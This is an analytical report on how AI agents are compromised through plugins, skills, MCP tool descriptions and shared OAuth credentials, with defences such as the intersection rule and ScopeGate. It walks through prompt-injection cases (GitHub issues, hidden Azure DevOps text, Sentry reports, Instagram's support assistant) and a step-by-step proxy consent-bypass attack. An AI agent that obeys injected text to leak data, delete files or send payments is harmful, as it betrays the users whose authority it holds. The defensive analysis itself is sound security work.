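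Having a plugin installed was enough to make someone vulnerable, even if the plugin had been reviewed and pinned. AIR estimates that millions of agents were vulnerable, which is not a count of attacks. It has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it says customers using them were safe. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

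The fix is a small change that makes the agent compare the code it receives with the approved version and stop if they differ. According to Constantin, Claude Code has had the fix since version 2.1.179 and Codex since version 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR blames the makers of the agents and says all four made the same design error. Only the agent can check what it has installed. Marketplaces could reduce the risk by accepting plugins only from certain hosting services, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users.

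Plugin4Shell also makes it harder for investigators to rely on reading the code, which is the main advantage of the code route. An investigator who relied on the marketplace's record would read the approved version, find nothing wrong and clear the plugin. They would instead need a copy of the files from the affected computer. Even then, the person who supplied the bad code might not be the plugin's author. AIR had earlier described the hijacking of 925 skills already in use, through takeovers of their repositories, and put the number of affected agents at 134,000.

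### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

OpenClaw has a public skill registry called ClawHub. When an operator installs a skill from it, OpenClaw treats the skill's instructions as reflecting what the operator wants.

Suwansathit and colleagues examine a skill named yahoofinance that exploited this assumption. It was presented as a share-price tool but had no financial functions. According to its text, users first had to install a separate program, and the agent passed this on as routine setup advice. The program was malware, with versions for Windows and macOS. OpenClaw had no check that would have caught the skill. At the time of the study, in April 2026, it installed skills without verifying a signature or comparing the files with an expected list.

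The user ran the malware by hand, so the gate never received a tool call. In this case the user was arguably the confused deputy. Any record would show a user installing a program on their own computer, apparently by choice.

Other malicious skills have turned up in the same registry. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 in a historical copy of ClawHub, some of which installed malware or stole data. The researchers didn't have time to examine everything their scanner flagged, so the real number was probably higher. They also found that attackers often upload many skills at once, so the 76 could be the work of far fewer people.

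OpenClaw has responded in part. Its security programme lists integrity checks for ClawHub skills and signed releases among its goals. Operators can now use their own program to check each plugin or skill before installation and allow it, block it or issue a warning. But by default, OpenClaw doesn't block dangerous code during installation, and it treats ClawHub as a trusted source. A package from an unfamiliar source triggers a warning, while one from ClawHub generally doesn't unless the registry has marked the release as suspicious.

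Suwansathit and colleagues blame the framework's design because it brings third-party content into a trusted environment without checking where it came from. OpenClaw's advice to install only from trusted sources is sensible, but awkward when OpenClaw treats a registry with this history as trusted.

### One plugin steering another's tools

The text route also lets one plugin, or text that it fetches, use authority that the user gave to a different plugin. ChatGPT's plugins had this problem in 2023. A user might trust one plugin to read web pages and another to handle email, without intending the first to influence the second. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that if a user had enabled both kinds of plugin, instructions on a web page could lead ChatGPT to call the email plugin and read private messages. Zapier, which supplied the email access, added a confirmation step. Rehberger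 placed the underlying fault with the platform and argued that one plugin should not be able to invoke another by default.

In March 2024, the security company Salt Security published a different set of ChatGPT plugin flaws, which involved logins. ChatGPT did not check that the person who completed a plugin's installation was the one who had started it, so an attacker could connect a victim's ChatGPT to the attacker's own plugin account. PluginLab, a toolkit for plugin developers, failed to verify users properly, which could expose their accounts on services such as GitHub. Several companies, including OpenAI, were at fault because each had left out an identity check, and each fixed its own part. OpenAI retired the plugin system in April.

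MCP brought back, in a slightly different form, the problem of one plugin steering another. The model reads the tool descriptions from all connected servers together, though users and developers tended to regard them as harmless documentation. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a description on one server could change how an agent used another server's tools, using a malicious server that led an agent to leak a user's WhatsApp messages through a legitimate WhatsApp server. The attack, known as tool poisoning, threatened anyone who connected an untrustworthy server alongside a useful one. No single patch could fix it, because every component was working as designed. Invariant Labs called on client developers to show users the full descriptions, pin server versions and separate servers from each other.

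Tool poisoning is especially hard to trace. The gate's record would show the main agent calling the WhatsApp server, so an investigation would naturally start there. The malicious server may not appear in the record, because the agent may never have called its tools.

A server can also cause harm just by passing on outside content. The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in the code editor Cursor, which trusted the data that MCP servers returned. If a server fetched outside content, an attacker could put text in it to redirect the agent and run commands with the developer's rights. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, and Cursor's makers fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025. They treated it as a fault in the editor, though other companies' servers had supplied the text.

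A similar case involved Sentry, a service that developers use to collect error reports from their software. Coding agents can read those reports to find bugs. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how the security company Tenet planted a fake report that led agents to run an attacker's code, even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data. The code could reach passwords and cloud credentials. When Tenet reported this in early June 2026, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and left the root cause in place, adding only a filter for one specific piece of text.

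Sentry's answer has some logic, since Sentry collects whatever errors software reports and can't know what every reader will do with them. The developer's agent is what acts on a report. But the agent's maker could reply, just as reasonably, that the developer chose to connect the agent to Sentry. The Next Web notes that ordinary security software missed the attack because every step in the chain was authorised, which also makes it hard to identify the company that should have stopped it.

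### How common malicious plugins are

Counts of malicious and vulnerable skills differ widely because they measure different things. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. These averaged four vulnerabilities each, so most were not the result of a single careless line. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability. That figure includes honest mistakes, so it does not mean that a quarter of skills are hostile.

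A rate of one in 630 is less reassuring for a company whose employees install thousands of skills than for someone who installs three or four well-known ones, especially since attackers can choose names and descriptions that people are likely to search for. The rate also excludes anything the researchers didn't detect.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) gives some idea of how often attackers use each of the two routes. It collects known malicious skills from several earlier sources, and 4,983 of them have labels for the type of attack. Of these, 66.6% run or deliver code, 33.5% manipulate the model's instructions, goals or memory, and 20.3% abuse privileges or tools. The figures add up to more than 100% because a skill can have several labels.

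The code route therefore looks about twice as common, but this may be partly because scanners are better at finding attacks in code. *SkillsMetric* (2026) tested automated checks that examine a skill without running it, using 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones made by the researchers. Attacks in code set off several of the checks, while attacks that relied on the meaning of the text produced weak signals or none. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 94% of the malicious skills got past existing scanners, including some that use language models. A collection of attacks that scanners have already detected therefore probably contains too few text attacks.

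Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 28 of OpenClaw's 470 security advisories (6.0%) to flaws in how plugins and skills reach users, compared with 121 for the gateway's network interface. But advisories describe flaws in OpenClaw itself, so a malicious skill that uses the system as designed may not lead to one.

These numbers will soon be out of date. Hereiz and colleagues found that activity on Claude Code plugins grew 8.8-fold in the six months after the marketplaces opened in October 2025. Claude co-authored 34.9% of the changes, so even when investigators identify a plugin's author, that person may not have written the line that caused the harm.

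### Whether an installed plugin is trusted code

According to OpenClaw's documents, an installed plugin is trusted code. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) records a March clarification that this trust extends to the commands a plugin runs. A change to the project's security policy, titled *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*, covers reports that show only a malicious plugin performing privileged actions. OpenClaw typically closes these reports without changing any code, unless the reporter shows that the plugin got past a real boundary.

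There are good reasons for this position. A plugin that runs inside the gateway's process has all of the gateway's rights on the computer, so hostile code could bypass a permission check between the two, and the check would give users a false sense of safety. The operator also chose to install the plugin, and if installing software counts as trusting it, a plugin that uses its rights has broken no rule of the system. Finally, the project received 470 advisories in under three months and needs a way to separate flaws it can fix from reports that only show that installed software can run.

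The position doesn't apply to every problem that involves a plugin. OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw that let a plugin's files be written outside their intended folder during installation, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.2.1. OpenClaw's security programme also covers third-party plugins and ClawHub skills. The dispute is over what a plugin may do once it is running.

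OpenClaw takes a much stricter view of the model. According to a May 2026 OSV advisory about configuration changes, the model "is not a trusted principal under OpenClaw's security model". This is reasonable because text can easily mislead a model, but it fits poorly with OpenClaw's instruction that operators also treat skill folders as trusted code. A skill's text is thus trusted when it enters the context, while the tool call it produces comes from an untrusted model. If the call does harm, OpenClaw's rules classify it as the model's action, although the plugin's author wrote the text that led to it.

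Those who want to confine plugins doubt that installing a plugin shows much trust in it. According to *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026), most developers install plugins without reading any of the source code, and the marketplaces have no central vetting, code signing or sandbox. Anthropic runs official and community marketplaces, and Claude Code accepts marketplaces with those names only from Anthropic's own repositories. But Anthropic states that it does not security-audit any MCP server, including those it lists in its directory. With Plugin4Shell, even operators who had read a plugin's code could end up running different code.

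Liu and colleagues argue for isolating what each skill can do, enforcing policy while the agent runs, and showing where guidance came from. Soldani wants organisations to govern plugins as they would any other third-party software. Claude Code confines plugin subagents slightly by ignoring any permission mode they set for themselves, but the same plugin's hooks still run with the user's full rights.

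OpenClaw is right about what its software can currently enforce, but that doesn't settle who should count as a separate party when something goes wrong. Someone who installed yahoofinance had agreed to let a stranger's skill help with share prices, and it is a stretch to treat that as agreement to malware. An operator can trust a plugin in the technical sense, by giving it full rights, and still have good reason to hold its author to the plugin's purpose.

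Plugins that add background services or connect new messaging systems need broad access, and some would stop working if each ran in a separate process with limited rights. Partial measures are easier to introduce. *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, a post from May 2026, describes a shared library that keeps a plugin's file operations inside its own folder. The library is meant to prevent mistakes, and the post says it is not a sandbox, because a plugin that can run shell commands can bypass it. A real sandbox seems worth the inconvenience for code from an open registry, with full rights for the few plugins that need them and whose authors the operator has some reason to trust.

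A sandbox around the plugin would do much less to protect against the text it gives the agent. The skill that described version history as clutter needed no rights of its own, since the agent deleted the files using the user's. Isolation would have to apply to the agent's actions while it follows the skill, when it may also be following the user's request and several other skills.

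## What an outside service sees when agents share a credential

Ana's permission gate had access to the name of the subagent that asked to pay 4,800 euros, although the saved approval didn't depend on it. Her bank received a request with a valid token but without the subagent's name, and it sent the money.

OAuth, the standard behind such tokens, gives each party one of four roles. The resource owner is whoever controls the account, here the firm. The client is the application that requests access. An authorization server obtains the owner's consent and issues the token, and a resource server, here the bank's payment system, accepts it. Model Context Protocol (2026) applies the same roles to MCP, with the AI application as the client, "making protected resource requests on behalf of a resource owner". The main agent, the payments subagent and both plugins all count as one client, because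 there is no role for a subagent or a plugin.

### The bank's record of the payment

The bank's log might contain a line like this:

```
2026-11-12 09:41:07  client=ledger-assistant  customer=firm-0713
scope=payments  transfer=4800.00 EUR  payee=...9026  result=ok
```

| Field | What the bank knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| client | It issued this token for the firm's assistant | Which part of the assistant made the request, or whether someone had copied the token |
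| customer | The firm gave the assistant access | Whether Ana, or anyone else at the firm, wanted this payment |
| scope | The token covers payments | That Ana's approval came from a 60-euro phone bill |
| transfer, payee | How much to send, and where | That the account number came from a stranger's email |

Every field is accurate, and the bank would have logged the same line if Ana had asked for the payment herself.

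With a bearer token, even the client field records only who received the token, which may not be who used it. Obsidian Security's *OAuth Vulnerabilities Every Security Team Should Know* points out that a stolen token gets around single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, because the service checks only the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate to the service, and recommends short-lived tokens. If a plugin's background program had copied the firm's token and used it, the bank's log entry would probably look the same.

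An investigator might learn more from the requests around the payment. The Model Context Protocol used to have a session identifier that could link them, but removed it in July 2026 so that any copy of a server could answer any request. A server can still create its own identifier for a piece of work and have the model send it back with each call. That would help group the calls, but the identifier passes through the model, and according to the protocol's security guidance, a server must not accept it as proof of who is calling.

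### A proxy with one identity for everyone

The service may also not receive the client's name. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that most MCP servers are in practice proxies, which pass requests to a service that existed before MCP. The proxy handles logins for many AI applications but connects to the service as a single OAuth client with one fixed identifier, called a static client ID. One reason is that the older service may have no way for new applications to register themselves.

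Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this. The proxy has to accept new applications automatically, and the service behind it has to remember a user's consent with a browser cookie. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The user connects a genuine AI application through the proxy. The service asks for consent, and the user agrees.
2. The service stores a cookie in the user's browser, which records consent for the proxy's client ID.
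3. The attacker registers a new application with the proxy and gives a web address of their own as the place to send the result of a login.
4. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for this new application.
5. The user clicks the link. The service finds the cookie, sees the same client ID as before and skips the consent screen.
6. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. This is a temporary string that an application exchanges for a token.
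7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the service, through the proxy, as that user.

The user consented to one application, but the service applied that consent to another because both connected under the proxy's name. The guidance calls this a confused deputy problem, and it closely resembles the case of Hardy's compiler.

The service receives the same client ID in both cases, so checking the ID more closely can't fix this. But the proxy can tell the applications apart because each registered with it separately, so the guidance requires it to get consent for each one. The proxy must keep a list of the applications each user has approved and check it before sending the user on to the service. If the application isn't on the list, the proxy must show its own consent page with the application's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the tokens.

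If the proxy remembers consent with a cookie, the cookie must be tied to the one application the user approved. The address that receives the code must match the registered one exactly. The proxy must set the cookie that tracks the login only after the user agrees, because otherwise an attacker can build a link that skips the consent page. The application's name is the least reliable item on that page. Auth0, which sells login software, notes that an attacker can register under a name such as "Official Coding App", so the user would do better to check the address.

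Obsidian Security found flaws that allowed one-click account takeovers in MCP servers from several well-known organisations. In its summary, the software vendor AuthZed names Wix, where the attack involved planting a cookie, and Square, where an attacker could bypass the consent step. Obsidian reported the flaws to the companies privately, so the findings show that real proxies made the mistake, but they aren't evidence that criminals exploited it.

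Requiring consent for each client keeps out a stranger's application. It would not have protected Ana, because her firm had knowingly approved the assistant and the stranger only needed an approved client to read some text.

### Why a server may not pass a token on

A proxy could avoid having its own identity by forwarding whatever token the AI application gave it. Developers call this token passthrough. The Model Context Protocol forbids it in the version of 28 July 2026, which the protocol's site lists as current.

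A server that accepts any token makes stolen tokens more useful, because a thief could present a token issued for another service and use the server to get data out. Passing tokens through to a service can also defeat the limits it places on particular clients, such as request caps.

The guidance also objects to passthrough because it can make logs unreliable. If the MCP server can't read the token, it can't tell one application from another. The downstream service may log the request under the identity in the token, even though the MCP server sent it. Someone investigating an incident would then have one log without the application's name and another with the wrong sender.

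The specification instead binds each token to an audience, the one server it is for. The AI application must name that server in the `resource` field when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token that wasn't meant for it. If the server needs to call another service, it obtains a separate token from that service's authorization server.

For Ana's firm, this means a token for the mail server doesn't work at the bank. If thieves broke into the mail plugin's vendor and took its tokens, they could read the firm's mail but couldn't spend its money. This protection requires an authorization server that supports the feature, and according to the specification, not all do.

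But the payments token in Ana's case was bound to the bank, and the subagent used it at the bank. Audience binding only restricts where a token works, so it can't establish who wanted the request or why. An article in SC Media suggests that organisations check, for every operation that lets an agent change something, whether the tool verifies that the user requested the action or only that the agent is allowed to call the tool.

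Separate tokens also divide the evidence. The bank's log would correctly name the MCP server as the caller, while the name of the AI application would be in the MCP server's own log. An investigator needs both, and they may belong to different companies with different ideas about how long to keep logs. (Tokens that name the whole delegation chain are one proposed answer.)

### GitHub, May 2025

GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. A month after its WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs used this to reach private data. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. The researchers posted instructions for an AI agent in an issue on the game's repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude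 Desktop, connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues.

The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The pull request included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and their plan to move to South America. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, then a new model. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

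The agent used the owner's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the issue. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because it was working on the owner's account.

GitHub would have had much more evidence than Ana's bank. It hosted the issue, knew which account had posted it, and received the requests that read the private repositories and opened the pull request. Someone at GitHub could probably reconstruct the attack afterward. But the owner was entitled to make each of those requests, and people sometimes move private work into public repositories on purpose, so GitHub couldn't have known at the time that a sentence in the issue had caused this move.

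Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone. It proposed using a product it sells to enforce a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also block legitimate work across two repositories.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan MCP tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys. It presented this partly as a defence against prompt injection. The scan addresses the most dangerous kind of leak, but it would probably have missed what the agent published in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to emigrate has no recognisable format.

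### Azure DevOps, July 2026

More than a year later, Manifold Security found much the same weakness in the official MCP server for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that instructions hidden in a pull request could make a reviewer's AI agent collect sensitive information using the reviewer's permissions. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), the text was in the pull request's description, where a browser didn't display it, and the agent could leak data from projects it had no reason to open. Microsoft had built a protection against such text, but it didn't cover one route.

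Azure DevOps had little chance of detecting this from the requests alone. Defra, the UK's environment department, explained in guidance it has since replaced that when the server runs on a developer's computer, it uses the login details already stored there to call Azure DevOps. The requests therefore appear to come from the reviewer, who is allowed to read those projects, even though the pull request's author is the one who benefits.

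As with GitHub, the service held the malicious text. It could search descriptions for text that people can't see, but developers also hide notes in pull requests for harmless reasons, such as explaining how to fill in a template. A warning would be reasonable, but refusing all such text would annoy many people who had done nothing wrong.

### Instagram, spring 2026

The 2026 takeovers of Instagram accounts were a real attack in which the service had the information it needed. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for tricking Meta's AI support assistant spread on Telegram on 31 May. The accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force briefly showed pro-Iranian images and messages.

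Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains what went wrong. People locked out of their accounts could ask the assistant to email them a password-reset link, but the system didn't check that the address they gave was the one registered for the account. An attacker could therefore name someone else's account, receive the link at their own address and, if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, log in.

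According to a filing with the Maine Attorney General (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. The true number may be lower because, as SecurityWeek explains, Meta counted resets that probably led to a stranger logging in, and some of those logins may have been by the real owners.

Meta's support system had its own authority to send reset links for other people's accounts, and it used that authority for strangers, so no one had to steal an account holder's credential. The system could have refused after comparing the address in the request with the registered address in Meta's records. Quarkslab fixed this kind of problem outside the model in its medical assistant.

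Meta says in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. That may well be accurate about the software, and Meta does plan to repair the address check. But it is a less convincing reason to separate the assistant from the incident, because Meta connected the assistant to a system that could hand over accounts, and the missing check was part of what made that connection unsafe. Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the attacks, and it also cancelled the outstanding links.

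### One cloud identity for many callers

In the GitHub and Azure DevOps cases, the service at least had the right user's name. It doesn't have that name when several people or agents share a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person.

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server lets agents manage an organisation's cloud systems and is separate from its product for Azure DevOps. PolicyLayer's *Azure MCP Server* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-26118, that could let someone without a login run commands on the server and then take over the organisation's Azure account. The server held cloud credentials and used them for callers it hadn't identified. Microsoft's patch of 10 March 2026 removed the vulnerable tool and required authentication.

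Here a caller would have used the server's authority for their own purposes, and Azure would have received the server's valid credentials. The server's operator couldn't have told Azure who the caller was either, because the server hadn't required callers to identify themselves. At best, the operator might have had a network address.

Requiring a login keeps out unauthenticated callers, but PolicyLayer, which sells security products, treats servers that accept a broad range of authenticated callers as a variation of the same problem. If the server identifies its callers but uses one cloud identity for all of them, Azure still can't tell them apart, and an employee with few rights can use the server's greater rights.

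The same thing can happen without any attack. Suppose the finance director of Ana's firm, who is allowed to pay any amount, sets up an assistant with the director's own bank login, then shares it with a bookkeeper whose limit is 500 euros. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to settle a bill for 3,000 euros, and it does. The bank records a payment by the director, who had no part in it, and the bookkeeper may not realise that the assistant doesn't enforce the limit.

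Whoever runs a shared agent can avoid this by checking that each person is allowed to make their request before the agent uses the shared login. The bank can't check this because it receives only the director's credential.

### What separate credentials would cost

An obvious remedy is to give each agent its own credential. The bank's log entry would then show `client=payments-subagent`, and the firm could cancel that credential without shutting down the rest of the assistant. An investigator would know to start with the payments subagent, but would still have to find out about the invoice plugin and the email, because the entry would identify only the subagent that made the request.

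Managing these identities is already difficult for whole applications. According to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) post about client registration, registering every client with every authorization server in advance is impossible. MCP's earlier solution was dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself automatically. In Auth0's example, 10,000 people using the same application leave the server with 10,000 registrations to manage. The registration page also has to be open to anyone, so attackers can flood it with junk. Giving every subagent its own credential would multiply these numbers, and many subagents exist for only a few minutes.

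The July 2026 specification deprecates dynamic registration, though it still works for now. The replacement is a client ID metadata document, a public file that describes the application and whose web address serves as the client ID. Stytch, another vendor of login software, considers it an advantage that the ID represents the application and not a particular installation. Services can therefore identify the calling product more reliably. However, two copies of the same assistant share a client ID, and the ID isn't designed to distinguish the subagents inside either copy.

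Some large services don't yet support either method. When Microsoft released its hosted MCP server for Azure DevOps, Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor couldn't connect to it. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) attributes this to Entra, Microsoft's login system, which supported neither dynamic registration nor metadata documents. If major vendors have trouble giving each application its own identity, they seem unlikely to give one to each subagent soon.

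Somebody also has to approve each credential, and Ana already had a dozen payment prompts to deal with. She would have little basis for judging whether a subagent called "invoice-reader-2" should have access to the bank. The firm could spare her the prompts by approving credentials in advance, but someone would then have to decide what every agent needs.

Dividing credentials by what they permit makes more sense than issuing one to every agent. Reading mail and paying bills should need different tokens, and the software around the model should attach the payments token only to calls to the payment tool. Two subagents that both read the same public repository can share a token with little harm. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a token limited to the Pacman repository would have kept the salary private no matter which agent held it. Invariant Labs also recommends restricting agents to the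 repositories they need, but warns that limits built into tokens can be too rigid for useful work.

Ana's firm could have asked its bank for a token that works only for payments to suppliers on an approved list. The bank would then have refused the 4,800-euro payment without knowing anything about subagents, plugins or emails. But someone at the firm would have to add each new supplier by hand, and the stranger might well email that person next, asking them to add one.

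## Checking each call against the authority of whoever caused it

The bookkeeper who paid a 3,000-euro bill with the finance director's login fits a formal definition of the confused deputy. Siu and colleagues write R for the permissions in their graph, each a pair of a principal and a resource it may access. The problem arises when the agent accesses a target although

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

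The agent uses its own permission to access a resource for a user who lacks that permission. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and could return the figures.

The request succeeds because the system checks only the agent's permission. If it also checked the employee's, it would refuse. The same reasoning extends to subagents, since any principal in the chain could be the one without permission. The remedy is to allow a call only if every principal in its chain may make it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, writes this as an intersection:

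authority of the call = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

Here p₀ is the person who started the task and pₖ is the agent making the call. Adding another agent to the chain can remove permissions but never add any. If the bookkeeper may pay up to 500 euros and the assistant may pay any amount, the intersection allows payments up to 500 euros, so the 3,000-euro payment fails.

The tool that carries out the call has to enforce this result. Besanson warns that a tool may check only the subagent's own credential, which would let the subagent do things the rest of the chain could not. He also allows for actions that need only one of several people's authority, such as an emergency exception that any senior clinician can approve. Operators must declare those cases explicitly, because an agent that needs only one person's authority by default will act without approvals it should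 have had.

### From Java to Android

Java needed a rule like this in the 1990s, when browsers ran small programs from websites alongside trusted library code. A program with no right to delete files could call a library function that did. Java's solution was stack inspection, which checks the call stack, the computer's list of functions that have started and not yet finished, each called by the one before. Each piece of code gets a fixed set of permissions, typically based on its origin, and a request succeeds only if all the code on the stack has the necessary permission (Abadi and Fournet, *Access Control based on Execution History*, 2003). Critics thought the method depended too much on details of how Java worked, but Wallach and Felten showed in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (1998) that each decision corresponds to a proof in a general logic of access control.

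Stack inspection would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from collecting statistics, since the customer presumably had no right to write to STAT. Java handles such cases by letting trusted code restore its own permissions for a particular step, which Abadi and Fournet call dangerous without adequate checks first. Hardy's programmers could have restored the permission only for the line that wrote the statistics. In an agent, a tool's ordinary code should restore the permission, not the model.

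Android had a similar problem. Users approved each app's permissions separately, but apps could send each other messages, so an app without a permission could act through one that had it. Felt, Wang and colleagues found in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011) that the Settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when its own buttons sent it a message, and that it accepted the same message from any other app. They built attacks using 15 vulnerabilities in five of the 16 system apps that came with Android 2.2. Of the 872 apps they surveyed, 320 had both significant permissions and an unprotected public component, which put them at risk but didn't necessarily make them all vulnerable.

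Felt and colleagues' defence, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions after it receives a message from a less privileged app. It prevented all the attacks they had found. They built it into the operating system because they didn't expect app developers to fix a problem that harms users rather than the app whose permissions are misused. Plugin vendors are in much the same position. Felt and colleagues expected most apps to need few changes, though some would have to request more permissions.

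### Ana's payment under the intersection rule

Suppose the principals in Ana's assistant have these permissions:

| Principal | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Ana | read mail, list invoices, pay |
| Main agent | read mail, list invoices, pay |
| Mail plugin | read mail |
| Invoice plugin and its subagent | read mail, list invoices |
| Payments subagent | pay |
| The stranger | none |

If the invoice plugin's subagent asks the payments subagent to send money, the chain consists of Ana, the main agent, the invoice subagent and the payments subagent. The invoice subagent isn't allowed to make payments, so the gate blocks the call. An approval saved under the payments subagent's name would have let the call through, because the payments subagent makes it.

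In the actual attack, the main agent passed on the list of invoices, so the chain contains only Ana, the main agent and the payments subagent:

{read mail, list invoices, pay} ∩ {read mail, list invoices, pay} ∩ {pay} = {pay}

The gate allows the payment. The mail and invoice plugins had already finished their work, and the stranger was never in the chain.

The rule also has a drawback: the payments subagent can pay only if the main agent can too. A firm that didn't want its main agent to have access to money would have to give it access anyway, or make an exception like Java's.

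### What agent frameworks check

The 4,800-euro call did contain one suspicious detail, the account number, which a gate can check without knowing where it came from. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three software packages for building agents to see whether they make this check. The "capability gates" in the title control which tools are exposed and are unrelated to the unforgeable references that Hardy wanted.

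The June 2026 audit covered LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three control which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether the argument values in a particular call are authorized.

LangChain takes the tool's name and arguments from the model's output, finds the tool, generally checks the arguments' format, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. Developers can add human approval to either. Stripe's toolkit limits the permitted actions and uses a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies. Stripe's remote server may do further checks, but the audit examined only public code.

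To demonstrate the problem, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. A format check couldn't have caught this, because an attacker's account number has the same format as any other. The call was written in advance and the merchant's system was simulated, so the test shows what LangChain does with a bad call but not how often models produce one.

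In a companion test of 27 models, cheaper models attempted a forbidden action 60.3% of the time on average, and flagship models 18.9%, when the injected text presented it as part of the user's task. Presentation made a large difference in a separate comparison, where Mistral Large attempted 2.7% of crudely worded requests and 45.9% of those disguised as part of the task.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed solution is ScopeGate, a program that checks each call before the tool runs and involves no language model. It has five stages:

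1. **Scope.** It refuses any tool that the operator's policy doesn't list.
2. **Authorization.** It refuses a restricted argument, such as an account or destination, unless the value is on the operator's list.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the operator's limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Some calls need a key from trusted software, which helps prevent a repeated request from causing a second payment.
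5. **Default deny.** It allows only calls that pass every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

ScopeGate refused the payout call that LangChain had run. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, which included misspelled tool names, invisible characters and strange amounts. An earlier version had let one of these through because the special value "not a number" passed a simple comparison with the money limit.

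In a further test, a model called GLM-5.2 received ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal and tried again 40 times. Twenty-nine of these attempts were unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine were malformed and two were harmless. ScopeGate refused none of the calls in a separate set of ten harmless ones.

One author wrote the policy, the attacks and the program behind these results, and all the payments were simulated. Ten harmless calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would interfere with legitimate work. Even if they were a random sample of real work, seeing no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of around 25%. The attack results are more convincing because it is hard to use persuasive text to change the result of a short program that compares values with a list. But someone has to write the list by hand for every tool.

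ScopeGate would have stopped Ana's payment if her firm had listed its suppliers' accounts, just as a bank token limited to approved suppliers would have. A limit of 5,000 euros would not have stopped it. Mellafe Zuvic insists that nothing on the list may come from a model's output, even indirectly, so Ana's assistant couldn't add suppliers.

ScopeGate's published decision procedure doesn't consider who makes the request. The bookkeeper and the finance director would get the same answer for the same call, as would the main agent and any plugin's subagent. ScopeGate checks what the call contains, so it complements the intersection rule, which checks who is in the chain.

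Where the check runs also matters. Surapani and colleagues observe that a check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce its decisions, while a check at the outside service is harder to bypass but often receives only the credential. ScopeGate can run inside the application, as a local proxy or at a central gateway, but the tests covered only running it inside the application.

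### The plugin that nobody called

The main objection to the intersection rule is that a plugin can influence a call without being one of its callers. When the malicious OpenClaw skill described version history as clutter, the main agent deleted the files after a request from the user. The user and the agent both had permission to delete files, so the rule would have allowed the deletion. The skill's author was not in the chain of callers because the skill was only text in the model's context. A list of permitted arguments might not help either, since deleting files from one's own project is normal.

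Surapani and colleagues explain this with two graphs. One records who gave authority to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. The intersection rule uses the first graph, while prompt injection works through the second. They argue that a gate has to check both graphs when deciding whether to allow a call.

Abadi and Fournet identified the same weakness in stack inspection. Suppose program A calls B, B returns a misleading result, and A then calls C. B is no longer on the stack by then, so the check on C doesn't include B's permissions. They propose keeping a running set of permissions and intersecting it with those of every piece of code that runs, including code that has finished. Trusted code can restore permissions explicitly, as in Java.

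In Ana's case, the gate would block the 4,800-euro payment, because the mail and invoice plugins have both run and neither is allowed to make payments. But it would also block payment of every genuine invoice, because the assistant has to read the mail to find them. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann make the same criticism of the history-based approach, which they consider safe but liable to block authorized code.

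### Labels that follow the data

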